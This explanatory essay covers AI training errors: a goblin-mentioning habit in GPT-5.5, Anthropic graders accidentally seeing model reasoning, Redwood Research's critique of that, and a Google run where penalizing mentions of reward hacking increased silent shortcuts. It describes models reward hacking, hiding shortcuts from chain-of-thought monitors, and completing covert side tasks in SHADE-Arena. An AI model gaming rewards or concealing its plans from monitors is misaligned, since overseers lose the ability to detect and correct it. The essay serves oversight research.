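Neuringer's pigeons kept pecking after food no longer depended on it. The habit also survived in GPT-5.5, but that does not show that it could outlast the reward. Retiring the personality did not necessarily end its reward. It removed the instructions that had brought out two-thirds of the goblins, so mentions would have dropped even if the model had stayed the same. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 started training before anyone had found the cause, so its training may have included the faulty reward, and its fine-tuning data certainly included the creatures.

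The company removed the faulty reward and filtered out training data with creature words. This was a sensible repair, but making both changes makes it harder to tell how much each cause contributed. A clearer test would be to train a model without the faulty reward but leave the old examples in its data.

These corrections came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees noticed its habit of mentioning goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the tool. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction is never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Such an instruction suppresses a habit without training it away. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblin references.

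### Anthropic's exposed reasoning

The other two errors involved the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Developers read this text for signs that a model plans to cheat or deceive. If the reward also depends on the text, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, which would make the text less useful for detecting such plans.

Anthropic (2025) stated in a December revision of a document about its model Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) then disclosed that, because of an error, the code that scored Claude Mythos Preview had access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of its reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected training on operating a computer through its graphical interface, on office work, and on a small set of tasks in science,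 technology, engineering and mathematics. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The reasoning affected the reward only if the scoring code used it. A program that only checks the totals in a spreadsheet would ignore the reasoning, even with access to it. But Anthropic says that preference models, which are reward models trained on comparisons, also received the reasoning in some cases. Such a model could give an answer a lower score if the reasoning included a plan to cheat.

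Even a small deduction can have a large effect. Suppose a model writes four solutions to a programming task, all of which pass the tests by the same shortcut, and two of them mention the shortcut in their reasoning. If the grader deducts 0.1 points for the mention, the scores are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9. Under GRPO, the two solutions that don't mention the shortcut get an advantage of +1, and the two that do get −1. A deduction of 0.01 would produce the same advantages, because GRPO divides each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation of the scores. Training would then make the model less likely to mention the shortcut but no less likely to take it.

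In that case, keeping quiet earns reward, so it is not superstitious. The developers applied the reward incorrectly, because the grader received text that should have been withheld.

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but it thinks some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets is plausible. Its tests give limited evidence either way. The model did just as well on math problems when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was not hiding useful information in the exact wording. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a side task without being caught, it succeeded in about 3.8 percent of transcripts with long reasoning, compared with about zero for previous models. But Opus 4.6 had trained with the same error, so the error alone does not readily explain the increase.

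Before training, the company examined its environments for tasks that a model could exploit and for instructions that did not match the reward, and it fixed many problems. During training, a separate monitor looked for bad behavior. In a trial of one key component, the monitor reliably flagged about 90 percent of the known tricks for earning undeserved reward. Neither check was aimed at this kind of error, in which the grader receives the model's reasoning. That can happen even when the instructions are clear, the reward is sensible, and the model behaves well.

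### Redwood Research's criticism

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the safety organization Redwood Research objects mainly that this was not the first such error. A separate fault had exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning to the reward, in fewer than 0.01 percent of samples but near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this.

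Redwood Research suggests that someone could probably have found the larger error by inspecting the exact input to the reward code in 100 random samples. If 8 percent of episodes have the error, the chance that 100 random episodes include no affected ones is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,200. If only 0.01 percent have it, the chance of including at least one is about 1 percent. To recognize the error, the reviewer would also have to know that the grader was not supposed to see the reasoning.

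Redwood Research also proposes an automatic test that would work on a larger scale. A program takes a recorded episode, changes only the reasoning, and checks whether the reward changes. This directly tests whether the reward is contingent on the reasoning. Redwood Research estimates that finding the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of work, and setting up a fairly reliable process to prevent it a couple of weeks.

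The organization acknowledges that these estimates are speculative because it does not know how Anthropic organizes its training. It praises Anthropic for reporting the errors openly and notes that the company's assessment of Mythos Preview's risks did not depend much on the model's reasoning. It worries more that similar carelessness could be dangerous with more capable models. Anthropic also writes that the errors it found while developing Mythos Preview reflect a standard of rigor that would not be enough for such models.

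Readers disagreed about whether the exposure had any effect. One commenter on Redwood Research's post argued that it could not have, because a program could check the results of the affected tasks. On this view, if the task was to fill in a form, only the correctness of the form would matter, not what the model thought while filling it in. Others replied that a reward model's instructions might well include general rules of conduct, and that even a grader meant to judge only the finished task might mark down a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic's remark about preference models supports the second view, at least for some of the episodes.

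Commenters on the same post report that, among later models, the error also affected 7.8 percent of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 but far fewer for Opus 4.8. The reduction made no significant difference to success in SHADE-Arena or to tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. Opus 4.8 had less control over what it wrote in its reasoning than other recent Anthropic models, as one would expect if exposure to the error had taught the earlier ones some control. However, the models also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the error.

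Redwood Research believes that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but doubts that these accidents are the main reason. Its leading explanation is that the models do not strongly separate reasoning from answers. They sometimes reason in the answer, where the reward is supposed to apply, and what they learn there may carry over to their separate reasoning. Mentions of goblins spread in a similar way from Nerdy answers to others.

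Habits of reasoning could also pass from one model to the next. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic had it imitate transcripts from earlier models, which had imitated still earlier ones. The oldest models had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If a later model still leaves such content out because its predecessors did, the omission no longer needs to be rewarded. Like the goblins in ordinary answers, it would be superstitious in the descriptive sense without any accidental reinforcement. Anthropic describes this as an indirect incentive but does not report how strong it is.

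### Google's misapplied penalty

An error at Google is the clearest evidence that exposing a model's reasoning to the reward can change that reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. Figures for the run appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

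The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. Over the course of training with the penalty, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that are associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

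The 61 percent drop overstates how much the model concealed. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently and 89 openly. If the 26 percent increase in suspicious features reflects a similar increase in shortcuts, it took 126 at the end, about 46 silently and 80 openly. On these numbers, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, but open ones fell by only a tenth. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, probably in fewer or milder words. The calculation is rough, because suspicious features are only an indirect sign of a shortcut.

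To check whether the penalty was responsible, Google looked at a comparable run after it had removed the reasoning from the reward's input. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI or Anthropic had, because it compares training with and without the suspected cause, but it covers only two runs.

In this case, the developers meant to penalize the model for taking a shortcut, but they penalized it for mentioning the shortcut instead. The model could avoid the penalty and earn reward by taking the shortcut and leaving it out of its reasoning.

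The correction was to exclude the reasoning from the reward calculation again. This stops new training from favoring silence, but does not by itself reward openness. If a model that had learned to keep quiet continued to do so after the penalty ended, its silence would be superstitious, because it would no longer increase the reward.
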